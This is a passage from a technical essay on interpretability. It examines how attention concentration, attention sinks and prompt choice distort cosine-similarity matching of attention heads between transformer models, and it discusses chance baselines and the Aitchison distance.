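The score against an even head thus depends only on how concentrated $A$ is. In the three-token example of the previous section, candidate B was an even head and the anchor head had a squared norm of 2.48, so the formula gives $\sqrt{1.83/2.48} = 0.86$, as found there. Any other anchor head with that norm would also have scored 0.86, including one that mostly attended to the current token.

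Cancer researchers deliberately use the same quantity to measure flatness. They describe the mutations in a tumour by "signatures", which are lists of 96 proportions. *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* defines a signature's flatness as its cosine with the uniform distribution, and notes that flat signatures can make it harder to extract the signatures in a set of tumours.

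A sharp head has a norm of $\sqrt{n}$, so its score against an even head is $\sqrt{H_n/n}$. If two heads are both sharp and one attends to a random visible token in each row, they agree in row $i$ with probability $1/i$, so their expected score is $H_n/n$.

| Tokens | Lowest possible score | Two sharp heads, random targets | Sharp head and even head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
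| 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

This affects which candidate the search selects. Suppose a sharp anchor head has no counterpart in the comparison model, and the candidates are several sharp heads with unrelated targets and one even head. On 50 tokens, the sharp candidates score around 0.09 and the even one scores 0.30, so the search selects the even head even though it isn't a counterpart. It would also select the even head for every other sharp anchor head without a counterpart.

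Something like this may have happened when Zhao and colleagues matched the 5,120 heads of Qwen2-72B to those of Qwen2-0.5B, a model from the same family with a few hundred heads. One head of the small model was the usual best match for more than 1,200 heads of the large one. They take this as a sign that the large model's attention patterns are redundant. That may be right, but a very diffuse head would also be the best match for many heads, and they don't report what this head attends to. The mutual best match filter from the previous section would remove most pairs of this kind, because the best match for a head that spreads its attention evenly is always the most diffuse head in the other layer.

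### How much each row counts

One can split the cosine of two matrices into the cosines of their rows. With $A_i$ and $B_i$ for row $i$ of each matrix,

$$\cos(A,B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\cos(A_i,B_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert B_i\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

Each row's weight in the score is proportional to the product of its norms in the two matrices, so sharp rows count more than diffuse ones. The weights add up to 1 if the two heads are sharp and diffuse in the same rows, and to less otherwise. For a sharp head and an even head on 50 tokens, they add up to 0.85, so a mismatch in concentration lowers the score by itself.

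For two sharp heads on 50 tokens, every row has a weight of 2%. For two nearly even heads, row $i$ has a weight of about $1/(i\,H_n)$, so the first row makes up 22% of the score, the first five rows 51%, and the last 25 rows 15%. The score of two nearly even heads therefore depends mostly on the first few rows, where a head can attend to only a few tokens.

An alternative is to take the cosine of each row separately and average the results, giving all rows equal weight. *EIT* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this to measure how similar the heads in a layer of a translation model are, averaging over rows, pairs of heads and test sentences. The two versions can differ widely. For example, two heads might both spread their attention evenly at the first 45 of 50 tokens, while at each of the last five, each head attends to a single token, different from the other head's. The row-by-row average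 is then 45/50 = 0.90. The flattened matrices have an inner product of 4.39 and squared norms of 9.39, so their cosine is 0.47.

The flattened version seems better suited to finding heads with a specific job. A head that reacts only to certain words has few sharp rows in most texts, and those rows show what it does. Equal weights would make it look much like any other head that is diffuse the rest of the time. But equal weights also let the later tokens of a diffuse head meaningfully affect the score. A large gap between the two scores would show that the heads agree in their diffuse rows and not in their sharp ones, or the reverse.

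Averaging by row doesn't remove the effect of concentration, though. Two even heads still score 1, and the current-token and previous-token heads still score $1/n$. A sharp head and an even head score 0.65 on 5 tokens and 0.26 on 50, only slightly less than with flattened matrices.

### Concentration and the chance level

The squared norm of a row is a known measure of concentration. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use it to predict whether a model's answer is right. They express it as the 2-Rényi entropy,

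$$H_2(A_i)=-\log\sum_j A_{ij}^2$$

which is 0 for a sharp row and $\log i$ for an even one. The squared norm is $e^{-H_2}$, and its inverse can serve as the effective number of tokens that a row attends to.

Ostmeier and colleagues also show that 1 minus a row's squared norm equals the trace of the softmax's Jacobian, which measures how much the attention weights change when the scores before the softmax change. The weights in a sharp row hardly change. If two retrained copies have slightly different scores but the same token gets most of the attention in both, their rows are almost identical and the cosine is near 1. If a different token gets most of the attention in one copy, the cosine is near 0. Sharp rows therefore tend to give cosines near 0 or 1, while diffuse rows give intermediate or high ones.

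How high do unrelated rows score? A paper on simulated tumour data, *Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator*, puts the average cosine of two random non-negative vectors at 0.75. That is the value for long vectors whose entries are spread uniformly between 0 and 1: the product of two independent entries averages 1/4, the square of an entry averages 1/3, and the ratio is 3/4. Attention weights have a different distribution, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. If the scores in a long row follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently in the two heads, the same calculation gives

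$$\cos(A_i,B_i)\approx\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{s}\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{2s}}=e^{-\sigma^2}$$

where $s$ is a score. The result is 0.78 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.37 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.11 for $\sigma = 1.5$. The heads have nothing in common in any of these cases. If training makes the scores in one layer larger than in another, unrelated heads in that layer will look less similar.

A more general chance level needs no assumption about the scores. Take the actual matrices of two heads and shuffle the visible weights within each row of one of them. This keeps every norm but scrambles where the head attends. On average over all shuffles, row $i$ then contributes $1/i$ to the inner product, as it does against an even head, so the expected score is

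$$c_{\text{shuffle}}=\frac{H_n}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

This equals the product of the two heads' scores against an even head. The three candidates in the previous section's example, with their actual scores, come out as follows:

| | Actual score | Expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (mostly previous token) | 0.993 | 0.78 |
| Candidate B (even) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Candidate C (current token) | 0.44 | 0.67 |

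Candidate B is no more similar to the anchor head than its spread alone would make it, and candidate C is less similar than an equally concentrated head with random targets would be, but you can't see either fact from the raw scores.

Unlike shuffling prompts, shuffling within rows still lets us detect the match between two heads that always attend to the previous token. The shuffle lowers their expected score to $H_n/n$, where $H_n$ is the $n$th harmonic number. On 50 tokens this is 0.09, far below their actual score of 1.

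There are precedents for both ways of setting a baseline. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads by their value and output weights, using the Frobenius cosine of matrices that describe which directions each head reads from and writes to. Two random heads do not score 0 there either. For heads of width $d_{\text{head}}$ in a model of width $d_{\text{model}}$, the paper derives an expected score of about

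$$\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d_{\text{model}}+d_{\text{head}}+1}$$

With widths of 128 and 768, this is 0.143, and a simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same figure. No formula is available once the comparison also accounts for which directions the model's activations use, so the paper relies on simulation alone.

The other precedent, *Distinct mutational signatures characterize concurrent loss of polymerase proofreading and mismatch repair*, also comes from cancer research. The researchers shuffled the 96 entries of each of their signatures, which preserves its sparsity, and found the best match for the shuffled signature in a reference database. They repeated this 10,000 times. Because each repetition includes the search, the resulting distribution of best-match scores accounts for both the signature's concentration and the advantage of picking the best of many candidates. The same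 could be done for heads by shuffling the anchor head's rows and rerunning the search over all candidates in the layer.

Comparing against shuffled rows is still a lenient test, because many heads favour recent tokens and many have an attention sink. Two heads with different functions will therefore often score above the shuffled baseline, so a score above it does not show that they are counterparts. A score near or below the baseline is good evidence that the heads have nothing in common except the spread of their attention.

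Concentration may also obscure the relationship between attention patterns and weights. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B a position in a vector space, based on the main directions of its query and key weights. Heads that were closer together had more similar attention, but the correlation was slight. Cho and colleagues suggest that the correlation is slight because heads in different layers receive differently organised inputs. Another possible reason is that two diffuse heads have similar attention matrices whatever their weights respond to.

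### What a score of 0.7 can mean

A small shift in position lowers the cosine score far more for a sharp head than for a diffuse one. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and the $k-1$ tokens before it, and a second head does the same one token further back. Away from the start of the text, the two windows share $k-1$ tokens, so the cosine of their rows is $(k-1)/k$. That is 0 for a window of one token, 0.5 for two, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

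Very different pairs can therefore end up with about the same score:

| Pair of heads | Score | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp head and even head, 5 tokens | 0.68 | only the first row |
| Two sharp heads, 50 tokens | 0.70 | the same target in 35 of 50 rows |
| Two diffuse heads with independent scores, $\sigma = 0.6$, long text | 0.70 | only their spread |
| Two windows of three tokens, one token apart, long text | 0.67 | two of every three tokens |

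The second pair agrees on most of the text, while the first and third would be false matches.

Real heads are rarely as pure as these. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorted the 100 heads of a model that runs the same five blocks of layers repeatedly, and found 3 previous-token heads, 2 that attend mainly to the current token, 2 other very sharp heads and 7 very broad ones. The remaining 86 fitted none of these types. Even the clearest previous-token head gave the previous token only 88% of its attention on average. If such a head gave the other 12% to the current token, and a second head gave 88% to the current token and 12% to the previous one, they would score 0.31 on 20 tokens. That is well above the limit of 0.05 but still low for two heads whose main targets are one token apart.

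Concentration can also change with the text. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted the entropy of each head's attention from token to token. In some heads the entropy always stayed below a tiny value, such as 0.00001, so practically all the attention went to one token. In other heads the entropy varied with the context. Two heads of this second kind can score high on one prompt and low on the next because both have become sharper, even if they are equally good counterparts on both prompts.

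Prompt length also affects the score within a single prompt set. Bali and colleagues asked for prompts of 15 to 80 tokens. A sharp head and an even head score 0.47 on the shortest of these and 0.25 on the longest, yet both values count equally in the average. Longer prompts lower the chance level, which may partly explain why stability fell with prompt length in their experiment. Zhao and colleagues limit the variation by cutting texts to 100 tokens before computing similarities, and by computing them only once a text has at least 20.

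Scores from different pairs of models are hard to compare for the same reasons. Zhao and colleagues report an average best-match cosine of 0.954 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B, and of 0.568 between Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B. Both comparisons use the same large model, so its concentration cannot explain much of the gap. But the smaller models may differ in concentration and in their number of heads, and the second comparison also had to align two different ways of splitting the text. The gap probably reflects a real difference between the model families, but these two scores are not enough to determine how large that difference is or whether 0.568 is above chance.

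Reporting the norms would help, and it takes almost no extra computation because the cosine calculation already produces them. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of attention during reinforcement learning, divides the entropy of each row by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, so that an even row gets 1 at any length. A similar adjustment could make the norms comparable across lengths. Bali and colleagues found a stability of about 0.70 in layer 5 of an 8-layer architecture and 1.0 in layer 1. The norms would show whether the heads in layer 1 are sharp ones that agree with their matches on nearly every token or diffuse ones that would match almost any diffuse head.

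## The effect of attention to the first token

The norm of an attention matrix measures how concentrated a head's attention is, but not where it goes. A head with concentrated attention may attend to a different word for each token, or it may put nearly all its attention on the first token in every row. A token that receives most of a head's attention regardless of the text is called an attention sink. Two heads with the same sink put most of their attention in the same place in every row, so the cosine similarity of their matrices is high even if they have nothing else in common.

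### How common sinks are

According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink while trying to run language models on very long texts using less memory. When they kept only the most recent tokens in memory, the model's predictions became far worse as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Always keeping the first four tokens as well solved the problem.

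The share of heads with a sink depends on how a sink is defined. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models, but the highest weight can still be modest. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) counts only heads that give the first token more than half of their attention on average. By this definition, 31 to 44% of heads have a sink in four BLOOM models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. Most heads in these models give the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it.

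These heads mostly had high numbers within their layers. BLOOM gives each head number its own fixed penalty for distance, so its heads, unlike those of a standard transformer, are not interchangeable.

### Why they form

The leading explanation for attention to the first token is that the softmax makes every row of the attention matrix sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the unneeded attention goes to the first token because that token is always there. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the causal mask makes the first token visible to all later ones, while the first token takes in nothing from them. If the software puts a start marker in that position, the marker's vector is the same for every text.

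A head that gives 95% of its attention to the first token adds little to the residual stream if that token's value vector is close to zero, as is typical of attention sinks. Attending to the sink would then effectively turn the head off. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low in the earliest layers and rises sharply around layer 2, where the norm of the token's hidden state also jumps.

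On a rival account, the model uses the sink to store information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research in which the sink carried global information that affected the output. With a causal mask, however, the first token's vector cannot depend on later tokens, so information about the rest of the text could only be stored at later sinks, such as punctuation marks. Some newer models have a gate that lets a head output nothing, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that such gates can suppress sinks, which also supports the off-switch account.

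### Inactive heads

If heads that attend mostly to a sink are inactive, removing them should make little difference. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, published at ICLR 2026. They compared 12 criteria for classifying a head as inactive, using 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they set the outputs of the heads selected by a criterion to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

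When the researchers selected heads by how much each attended to the first token, they could zero 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best other criterion for each model, they could zero 12.2%. For most models, that criterion was a small output relative to the other heads in the layer. The difference was largest in the OLMo models. In the instruction-tuned one, they could zero only 1.5% of heads when selecting by first-token attention, compared with 19.5% when selecting by output size.

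A strong sink on the first token is therefore weak evidence that a head is inactive. An inactive head could instead spread its attention over several tokens whose values are all close to zero, so we can't tell from attention matrices alone whether a head is inactive.

Whether a head attends mostly to the first token also depends on the text. In the same OLMo model, the heads with the most first-token attention were mainly in later layers on MMLU but in early layers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A head that does something specific on code may look like any other sink head if the prompts contain no code.

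Schallon's results suggest that sink heads, which attend mostly to the first token, could be retrained to do something else. Schallon randomly reinitialized the query, key and value weights of the sink heads in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model and retrained only those weights. The number of heads with at most half of their attention on the first token rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. The model improved on text like its new training data but got worse on other text, so it is unclear how useful the retrained heads were.

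### Two heads that share only the sink

Suppose two heads both put a share $s$ of a row on the first token, and each puts the remaining $1-s$ on a single other token, which is different for the two heads. They overlap only at the first token, so the inner product is $s^2$. Both rows have a squared norm of $s^2+(1-s)^2$, and the cosine is therefore

$$\cos = \frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

| Share on the first token | Cosine | Cosine without the first token |
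|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |

When two heads each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token, they score 0.94 even though they agree on nothing else. The score is still 0.94 when the whole matrices are flattened and compared on 50 tokens. At that length, two sharp heads with random targets and no sink scored 0.09.

The sink can also hide real agreement. Suppose an anchor head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on the previous token, while a candidate puts 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the previous. Away from the start of the text, their rows have a cosine similarity of 0.35. A second candidate that puts 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on an unrelated token scores 0.99, so the search selects it instead.

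The baseline from the previous section, which shuffles the weights within each row, does not reveal the problem because it also moves the sink's weight. For the two heads with a share of 0.8, the expected score after this shuffling is 0.13 on 50 tokens, which makes their actual score of 0.94 look like an excellent match. If we leave the first column in place and shuffle only the other visible weights, the expected score is 0.95, so the actual score is no better than chance.

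### How often the first token changes the answer

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) prove in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* that the example above is the limiting case. If two rows both put at least a share $s$ on the first token, where $s$ is above one half, their cosine is always higher than the formula's value. Any two rows with at least 80% on the first token therefore have a cosine between 0.94 and 1, whatever else the heads attend to. If half the heads in a layer have such rows, choosing the best match among them depends on differences in the second or third decimal place.

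To measure how much the first token affects similarity comparisons, Papamichalis and Ruane drew 50,000 random triples of heads from each of ten models in five families. For each triple, they determined which of two heads was more similar to the third, once with the first token included and once after dropping it and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the two answers were unrelated, they would differ in 50% of cases.

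| Model | Average share on the first token | Answers that flip (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 0.04 | 22.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 33.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 43.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 43.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.59 | 41.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 41.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 45.0% |

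Jensen–Shannon divergence and Euclidean distance gave similar results, so the problem is not specific to cosine similarity. The rates for all three measures ranged from 17% to 47%.

Some of these flips must be between nearly tied answers. In the image model, the special token that serves as the first token gets only 4% of the attention, yet dropping it flips more than a fifth of the answers. It would help to know how many flip when one drops a different token.

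The rates also don't carry over directly to the matching method. Papamichalis and Ruane averaged each head's rows into a single list of 64 weights instead of comparing flattened matrices. They used only rows from later in the text and only the attention to the first 64 tokens. The table gives the first token's share of that attention, so for the language models its share of a whole row is lower. The list also leaves out nearly all of a previous-token head's attention, because the previous token is almost always beyond the 64th. They tested random triples, whereas the matching method searches for the best match, which may stay the same after the change if it is well ahead of the other candidates. Papamichalis and Ruane leave row-by-row comparison to future work.

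Papamichalis and Ruane also repeated a 2019 analysis of BERT in which Clark and colleagues clustered the model's 144 heads by the similarity of their attention. In BERT, the main sink is the separator token at the end of the text, which gets most of the attention of 68 heads. With the sinks included, one cluster consisted almost entirely of these heads, and its overlap with the group of 68 was 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. After they dropped the separator and the special token at the start, the best overlap was below 0.5. The clusterings with and without these tokens agreed hardly more than would be expected by chance.

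They call the cluster an artifact of the convention, which seems too strong because 68 heads do use the separator as an attention sink. But the cluster shows only that these heads share a sink, and is no evidence that they otherwise attend to similar words.

### The Aitchison distance

Papamichalis and Ruane recommend a measure that separates the two questions. The statistician John Aitchison developed it in the 1980s for data that consist of proportions. For a row $p$ with $D$ visible tokens, let $g(p)$ be the geometric mean of its weights. One divides each weight by $g(p)$, takes the logarithm, and computes the ordinary distance between the resulting lists:

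$$\mathrm{clr}(p)_j=\ln\frac{p_j}{g(p)},\qquad d_A(p,q)=\lVert \mathrm{clr}(p)-\mathrm{clr}(q)\rVert$$

The logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, so $\mathrm{clr}(p)$ is the row of scores before the softmax, minus their average. The Aitchison distance between two heads is therefore a distance between their scores.

Now let $p_0$ be the weight on the first token, $g_{\text{rest}}$ the geometric mean of the other weights, and $p'$ the row after dropping the first token and rescaling. The squared distance splits exactly into a sink term and a content term:

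$$d_A(p,q)^2=\underbrace{\big(b(p)-b(q)\big)^2}_{\text{sink}}+\underbrace{d_A(p',q')^2}_{\text{content}},\qquad b(p)=\sqrt{\tfrac{D-1}{D}}\;\ln\frac{p_0}{g_{\text{rest}}}$$

The split works because dropping a token and rescaling leaves the ratios between the other tokens' weights unchanged. Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate this with three rows: an anchor (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), candidate A (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and candidate B (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). Candidate A divides its attention between the second and third tokens in the same 4 to 1 ratio as the anchor. Candidate B gives the first token the same share as the anchor does but reverses the ratio between the other two.

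| | Cosine | Cosine without first token | Sink term | Content term | Aitchison distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor and A | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Anchor and B | 0.996 | 0.471 | 0 | 3.84 | 1.96 |

The anchor is closer to B by cosine similarity when the first token is included, and closer to A when it is excluded. By Aitchison distance, it is closer to A in both cases. But if the anchor and B both had more than about 96% of their attention on the first token, the anchor would be closer to B by the full distance. It would still be closer to A by the content term alone, which doesn't depend on attention to the first token.

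The distance uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so masked tokens have to be left out. This is easy when comparing two heads row by row, because both heads can attend to the same tokens in each row. Weights that the computer has rounded to zero have to be replaced with a small number, and Papamichalis and Ruane use one millionth. This choice did not affect their flip rates, because their averaged rows contained no zeros.

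Weights close to zero are a bigger problem. Suppose that, without the first token, one head's row is (0.9999, 0.0001) and another's is (0.99999999, 0.00000001). The two heads pass on almost the same mixture, but their distance is 6.5, more than three times the distance between the anchor and B above. Papamichalis and Ruane found that weights below one millionth accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared content distance in any model. But averaging over many rows evens out tiny weights, and single rows of a sharp head could contain many more of them.

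The sink term also depends on how the head distributes attention among the other tokens, which makes it harder to interpret than the plain share on the first token. It compares that share with the geometric mean of the other weights, so it changes if some of those weights fall to nearly zero, even if the share stays at 0.8.

Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the first token rather than from the logarithms. Papamichalis and Ruane compared the content term with Jensen–Shannon divergence on rows without the first token. The two measures ranked pairs of heads almost identically overall, but the most similar head differed for 13 to 27% of heads.

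### Keep the sink, drop it or report both

Keeping the first token preserves the information that a head is at rest, or nearly so, on a given text, meaning that it puts almost all its attention on that token. If two retrained copies both have such a head, that is a real similarity between them. But the comparison loses almost everything about the head's other attention, so when a layer has several resting heads, the search pairs them almost arbitrarily.

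**Dropping the first token's column and rescaling** each row to sum to 1 makes attention to the other tokens easier to see, but discards how much attention went to the first token. It can also magnify noise. If a head puts 99.9% of a row on the first token, rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 1,000, and an inactive head may then match an active one because of differences too small to affect its output. The first row also disappears, and the second row, with only one token left, becomes the same in every head.

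A simple alternative is to set the first column to zero without rescaling the rows, then flatten the matrix as usual. Rows count in proportion to their norms, so a row with 99% of its attention on the first token hardly affects the score, while one with 10% there counts almost fully. This suits heads that attend mainly to the first token for most of a text and attend elsewhere at only a few tokens. It still discards the share of attention on the first token, and it gives no meaningful score for heads that attend almost entirely to that token throughout.

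Any version that drops the sink must first locate it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that sinks also occur at delimiters and common words such as "and". *One Token Is Enough* reports that the sink moves in diffusion language models. Papamichalis and Ruane found that dropping the first four tokens instead of one changed 1 to 18% of answers, even with the content term of the Aitchison distance. If the input has no start marker, dropping the first column also removes genuine attention to the first word.

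**Reporting both** means giving the share of each head's attention that goes to the first token alongside the similarity of its remaining attention. This loses the least information, but it doesn't produce a single ranking of candidates, and there is no general rule for combining the two numbers. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that were most similar to another head and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to 2,094 when they chose the heads by Jensen–Shannon divergence with the sink included, and to 64 when they used the content term. The order was reversed in Pythia-1.4B, where perplexity rose from 20 to 33 with the sink included and to 378 with the content term.

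They suspected that attention to the first token is informative in models whose heads differ widely in how much of their attention goes to it. A rule based on this idea fitted all nine language models. On three new models, the rule was right for one, wrong for another, and gave no prediction for the third.

When matching heads, it seems best to set aside those that attend mostly to the first token on nearly every row, report how many each copy has, and match the others without the first column. The size of the set-aside heads' outputs would then show which of them are really inactive.

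### The first token in the 2026 stability scores

Bali and colleagues do not describe removing the first token. They enable the start marker by default for both GPT-2 small and the small models, so the first column of each attention matrix probably corresponds to that marker.

How much this raises their scores is uncertain. Sinks tend to be stronger in larger models. Pythia-70M, about the same size as the 8-layer models of Bali and colleagues, had an average share of 0.08, compared with 0.68 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The effect may therefore be small in most of their architectures but substantial in their copies of GPT-2 small.

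Sinks could also distort the comparison between layers. In SmolLM2-135M, a small model that Papamichalis and Ruane examined, the first token received 0.01 to 0.15 of the attention in the first twelve layers and 0.68 to 0.92 in the later ones. If retrained copies have a similar pattern, unrelated heads will score higher in later layers than in early ones, which could account for part of the higher stability that Bali and colleagues found towards the end of the network. Anyone can test this by rerunning the search on the published copies without the first column of the attention matrices and listing the average share of attention on the first token for each layer.

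## The choice of prompts

Bali and colleagues describe their comparison of heads as task-agnostic. It doesn't require labelled answers, a target behaviour, or switching heads off to measure the effect. But a head has no attention matrix until the model reads a text, so every similarity score depends on the texts used. Two heads may have similar attention matrices on one list of prompts but not on another.

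In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how strongly the text determines attention in 67 models from many developers. For each document, they computed how much attention each token receives from all of a model's heads combined, weighted by the size of what the heads write from that token. The resulting profile for a model correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus on a different one. Some of the similarity between unrelated heads probably comes from this shared tendency to attend to certain tokens, although the study compared whole models, not pairs of heads.

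### The two prompt sets

Bali and colleagues had ChatGPT write their prompts. For the main set, they asked for 100 unfinished openings of 15 to 80 tokens, or roughly one to four sentences, that a small language model could continue. The kinds they requested include fantasy, mystery, diary entries, recipes, meeting notes, customer support chats, contract clauses, numbered lists, simple arithmetic and a few openings of Python functions or configuration files. The set is varied for its size, but it has only a handful of prompts of each kind. They also asked for all 100 in a single reply, so the prompts may share habits of style that ordinary web text does not have.

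The second set tests the effect of length. It has 20 texts of 50 words each, cut to their first 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 words. The instruction calls these words "tokens" and defines a token as any text between two spaces. The models' tokenisers split text more finely, for example by separating a comma from the word before it, so the 50-word prompts are longer than 50 tokens. The instruction for the main set doesn't define a token. The small models and GPT-2 small also use different tokenisers, so the same prompt can differ in length between them. Anyone who reuses these prompts should count the tokens with the model's own tokeniser.

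### Why scores fall with length

Bali and colleagues report that stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, particularly in the middle layers. They conclude that longer prompts make the interactions between tokens more variable, which reduces the agreement between copies.

This may be right, but the score would also fall if the heads agreed equally well at every length. As calculated earlier, two sharp heads with unrelated targets score 0.46 on 5 tokens and 0.09 on 50, because there are fewer places to attend to at the start of a text and the heads coincide more often by luck. Now suppose that two sharp heads choose the same token for a shared reason in a fraction $q$ of rows and choose independently at random in the rest. Their expected score on $n$ tokens is

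$$q+(1-q)\,\frac{H_n}{n}$$

where $H_n$ is again the harmonic number. The second term shrinks as the text gets longer:

| Real agreement $q$ | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | Fall from 5 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

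The fall is steepest where real agreement is lowest. We would therefore expect a steeper fall in the middle layers, which are the least stable, even if length had no effect on how well heads agree.

Searching for the best match adds to this. A 5-word prompt gives a matrix with only a few informative rows, so the candidates' average scores are noisier, and the highest of them is further above the true value. But chance similarity doesn't fall with longer prompts for every kind of head. Two heads that share a strong attention sink score high at any length, and so do two very diffuse ones, so how much of the drop comes from chance has to be measured.

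The control is the row-shuffling baseline described earlier, with the whole search repeated at each prompt length. The quantity to compare across lengths is $(s-c)/(1-c)$, where $s$ is the actual score and $c$ the shuffled one. For the idealised heads in the table, with the partner held fixed and the first column shuffled along with the rest, this equals $q$ exactly. If it stays level from 5 to 50 words in real models, the drop in $s$ comes from chance similarity, but if it falls, the heads do agree less on longer texts. For heads with an attention sink, the first column has to stay in place, so some real agreement on the first token counts as chance and the result is less exact.

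The length series allows a finer test. Each shorter prompt is the beginning of a longer one, and with a causal mask later words cannot affect earlier rows, so the attention matrix for the first 5 words is the top left corner of the matrix for all 50. The score can therefore change with length only because of the rows that the extra words add. One can run only the 50-word prompts, fix each head's partner using the main set, and plot the similarity of the two heads in each row against that row's chance level. This would take little work with the published copies.

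Matches made on very short prompts are unstable, so Zhao and colleagues set a minimum of 20 tokens.

### Heads that act only on some texts

Some heads do their characteristic job only on suitable text. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. If "Mr Dursley" appears early in a text and "Mr" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Mr" to the earlier "Dursley" and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. If nothing in the text repeats, most of the head's attention may go to the sink.

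Researchers look for induction heads with artificial text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) introduced a test that uses repeated sequences of 25 random tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears four times in a row. It scores each head by its average attention from each token to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the same token. Because the tokens are random, little else would explain attention to those positions. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

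Suppose an inactive head always attends to the start marker, and an induction head does the same except where the current token has occurred before. On a text of 51 tokens with three repeats, the two matrices agree in 48 rows, so their cosine is 48/51 = 0.94. If the text is instead the start marker followed by the same 25 random tokens twice, they agree in 26 rows and the cosine is 0.51. A true counterpart of the induction head would score close to 1 on both texts, but only the second text clearly separates it from the inactive head.

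Repetition in ordinary prose accounts for little of the attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend on 100 passages from novels, each 2,048 tokens long. Leaving sinks aside, about half of the attention went to the current token and the 64 before it. Only 3.4% went to induction targets, the tokens after an earlier occurrence of the current token or of something similar. Most heads also mixed several kinds of attention, and the median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common kind. A prompt of one to four sentences has fewer repeats than these passages, so the scores on the main prompt set probably reflect attention to nearby tokens and to the sink much more than induction.

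The subject of the prompts also affects which heads are active. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends to a sink, but active on computer code from GitHub. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found that some heads of little importance on general text became highly relevant for code, addition or languages other than English, with different heads for each. Several heads were active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse. If only a few of 100 prompts contain code, a code head's score comes almost entirely from texts on which it is dormant.

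#### Broad text and narrow datasets

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built to show what a head does across a wide range of texts. The paper applies it to heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied on one task. In both cases below, the earlier description turned out to be too narrow.

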